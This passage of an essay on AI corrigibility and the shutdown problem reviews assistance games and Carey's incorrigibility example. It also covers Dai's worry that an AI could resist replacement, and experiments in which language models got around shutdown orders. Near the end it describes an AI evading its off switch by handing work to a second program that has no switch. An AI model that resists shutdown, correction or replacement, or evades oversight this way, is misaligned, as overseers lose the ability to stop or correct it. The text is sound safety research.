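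Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same point in the 2022 blog post. Russell objected that the AI could become certain of terrible values only if its designers had ruled out everything else. He added that if the AI's final values differed from the true ones by 0.1 per cent, people would still get 99.9 per cent of the best possible result. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop learning once it expected no more useful evidence, even if it was still uncertain. For any rule that people can now write down, he expected the average of the values it still considered possible to be far from human values. The post concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

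Paul Christiano accepted the argument that uncertainty about values doesn't by itself make an AI corrigible once it has used all the evidence, so somebody still has to write a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers think that this is very difficult and had hoped that corrigibility would let them avoid it. But Christiano found it mostly plausible that value uncertainty could serve as a stopgap. As he understood Russell, cognitive science might improve quickly enough that people would always be content with an AI that optimized the current best guess about their values.

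Recent work on assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, has mostly made the learning faster. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person can show the robot the goal with a single action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helped people in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. These results are useful, but the sooner an AI identifies the goal, the sooner it stops needing people to tell it what the goal is. The learner also has to start with a set of possible goals that includes the right one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, the person's preferences are a hidden member of a given set. Vendrov's reply also assumes that the set includes the person's actual preferences, which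 is false when there is an unknown unknown.

### An error that the AI doesn't know about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated what can happen when the assumption fails. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of assistance game. In the example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that half of people value at 2 and the other half at −50. The AI doesn't know which kind of person it is working for, but it can learn from that person's orders.

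One AI in ten also has a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. It believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5 per cent of cases, a faulty AI is paired with a person who values the action at −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can make up.

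Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty AI is unsure about human values and learns from people as its designers intended, so it treats the order to shut down as evidence about which kind of person it is dealing with. But it thinks both kinds would benefit if it carried on, so it has no reason to stop.

If the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey tried two repairs. A large reward for shutting down made even the correct AIs shut down, so they did nothing useful. A reward equal to what the AI expected to gain by continuing worked when avoiding the switch left the AI slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the AI slightly better off.

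Carey also describes an unknown unknown in the strict sense. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the AI's model treats both actions as one, so it predicts the person's choices perfectly. The AI would pass a test like the one Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting missing features, but would take the worse action every time. If the better action were shutting down, the AI would ignore every order to shut down.

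Carey concludes that uncertainty alone could make an AI corrigible only if the AI were uncertain about everything that could matter. This nearly describes Armstrong's maximal model, but Carey considers reasoning over so many possibilities intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

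### A gap that never closes

Unknown unknowns might also make an AI more willing to accept correction. A robot that has learned how much its owner values vases gains nothing from another complaint about vases. But if its model has no variable for privacy, it can watch the owner for years without learning that privacy matters. If it also knows that its model has gaps, it never expects to finish learning from people, who could go on being informative indefinitely, so it has less reason to avoid shutdown while it learns.

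This works only if the robot believes both that its model of human values is missing something and that its owner is likely to object when the missing thing is at stake. A catch-all hypothesis gives the robot only the first belief.

Suppose a plan is worth 4 points by the values the robot represents. The robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the plan also does 20 points of harm to something it doesn't represent. Acting at once is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 points. Whether it waits for the owner's approval depends on how often it expects the owner to say "stop":

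| Harmful plans the owner stops | Harmless plans the owner stops | Value of waiting | Value of continuing after a "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 10% | 2.92 | −5.41 |
| 80% | 40% | 1.84 | 0.36 |

The residual uncertainty is the same in every row, but the robot waits and obeys only in the second row. In the first, it thinks the owner's objections are unrelated to hidden harm, so it ignores them.

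The designers therefore have to build in something like the second row, and the robot has to keep believing it. This is difficult because the robot never sees the harm that a "stop" prevents. To the robot, the owner seems to keep cancelling good errands. If it estimates the owner's error rate from that record, it may move towards the third row, and it will stop waiting once it thinks the owner cancels more than about 36 per cent of harmless plans. Like the robots that learned from pushes and demonstrations, it has trouble telling a missing value from noise.

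The robot may also learn to predict the owner's objections without understanding them. If the owner always cancels errands to the neighbours' house after ten at night, the robot can learn that rule without any concept of privacy, and so has less need to ask. It still needs the owner for objections it can't predict, but those are the ones it is most likely to take for the owner's mistakes. The designers could prevent the robot from revising its opinion of the owner, but then it would also defer to someone with poor judgment, such as a toddler.

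The connection is easier to make for very large harms. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an urgent request to shut down should make an AI take rare catastrophes more seriously. Suppose an AI thinks its plan is worth 10 points and has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a loss of a million points, so the plan's expected value is 9.9. If people are a thousand times more likely to make an urgent request when a catastrophe is coming, the request raises that chance to about one in ten thousand, and the expected value falls to about −90. The AI doesn't need to know what the catastrophe would be, but it must believe that people can see one coming and give catastrophe a very low utility. Thorstad compares advanced AIs to a dog that doesn't always obey but won't eat its owner, and thinks further argument is needed to show that such AIs will lack these beliefs.

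But the AI will often know things that people don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that private information can make an AI bypass its switch even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the code will work on:

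| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2, which averages 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 points if the AI runs code for version 1 immediately and asks only about code for version 2.

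Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer to a person without loss if the person's information includes everything relevant that the AI knows. But people who know about a value the AI is missing don't usually know everything else that the AI knows. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the AI defers less to a better-informed person, so telling people more may not help.

### Wasted resources and resistance to replacement

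A robot loses very little by stopping one errand. But people may also want to replace an AI altogether, as Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of Armstrong's 2019 proposal. Armstrong had said that the fuzziness in the AI's picture of human values would never completely go away. Dai replied that such an AI could waste an enormous share of the universe's resources on values that people might have had but don't. People would need to be able to shut it down before it used up too much, so its safety would depend mostly on their ability to correct it.

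Dai also expected the AI to obstruct people who tried to settle their own values. Take the person whose simulated selves disagreed about population ethics. Suppose the AI weights their views by how common they were, and the real person later decides in favour of average happiness, the least common view. A new AI built on that decision would pursue a view that has only 15 per cent of the weight in the old AI, so the old AI has a reason to prevent the change. In the off-switch game, the person's choice is evidence about a fact the robot doesn't know. Here the AI already knows every fact about the person's potential opinions, so it learns nothing from the decision. It would accept the decision only if its designers had specified that people's later choices should override the weights.

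Armstrong answered that his proposal was closer to a design for a low-impact AI, and that he was not trying to design a corrigible one. He was willing to accept a known loss from fuzziness to avoid the likely failure of an AI that maximizes the wrong thing. He thought this was especially reasonable if, as he believed, human values have diminishing returns.

How much this helps depends on how many candidate values the AI considers. Suppose people have five values, and the AI spreads its resources equally over a longer list that includes them. This is the share of the best possible result that people get:

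| Candidate values | No diminishing returns | Returns grow as the square root of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 71% |
| 100 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 7% |

Diminishing returns make the loss much smaller, but an AI with a very broad model, such as the maximal model, still wastes most of what it has. Returns that diminish faster than the square root would support Armstrong's view more strongly.

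Armstrong's answers deal better with waste than with resistance to replacement. A low-impact AI would have to count interference with its own off switch as a large impact, and nothing in the proposal ensures that it does. Dai had also referred him to Jessica Taylor's review of several ways to represent people's uncertainty about their own values, which concluded that none would make an AI corrigible. Armstrong replied that his approach was different because he didn't assume that people have a utility function to discover. This difference makes people's decisions more important but doesn't give the AI a reason to respect them.

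### Accepting correction without being unsure

Other researchers have tried to make an AI accept correction regardless of what it believes about human values. This would help more with unknown unknowns, because the AI wouldn't have to recognize the gap before it obeyed.

One way to make an AI accept correction is to rank obedience above everything else. An AI that loses 1,000 points for evading shutdown will still evade it for a task worth 1,001. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. They use the AI's uncertainty about values to decide when it should ask for help, but don't rely on it for shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise uses a small set of separate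 utilities to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, without requiring the AI to be uncertain about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert an existing goal into one under which the AI accepts updates.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to remove the motive for resistance by training agents in gridworlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this can make agents pass up coins. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An agent with no preference about length presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

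Experiments suggest that whether a language model accepts shutdown depends heavily on how clear its instructions are. In a study summarized by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by strengthening the instruction and explaining how to carry it out. These models are now old. The results also don't show whether a model would treat a request to stop as evidence about values it had missed, because nothing in the task suggested that carrying on would harm anyone.

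A rule that gives shutdown orders top priority doesn't need a list of human values, but the AI still has to recognize such an order and know what would count as evading it. Suppose the designers forbid an AI to disable its off switch, and the AI hands its task to a second program that has no off switch. If the first AI's model doesn't represent this as evasion, it can obey the rule while people can no longer stop the work.
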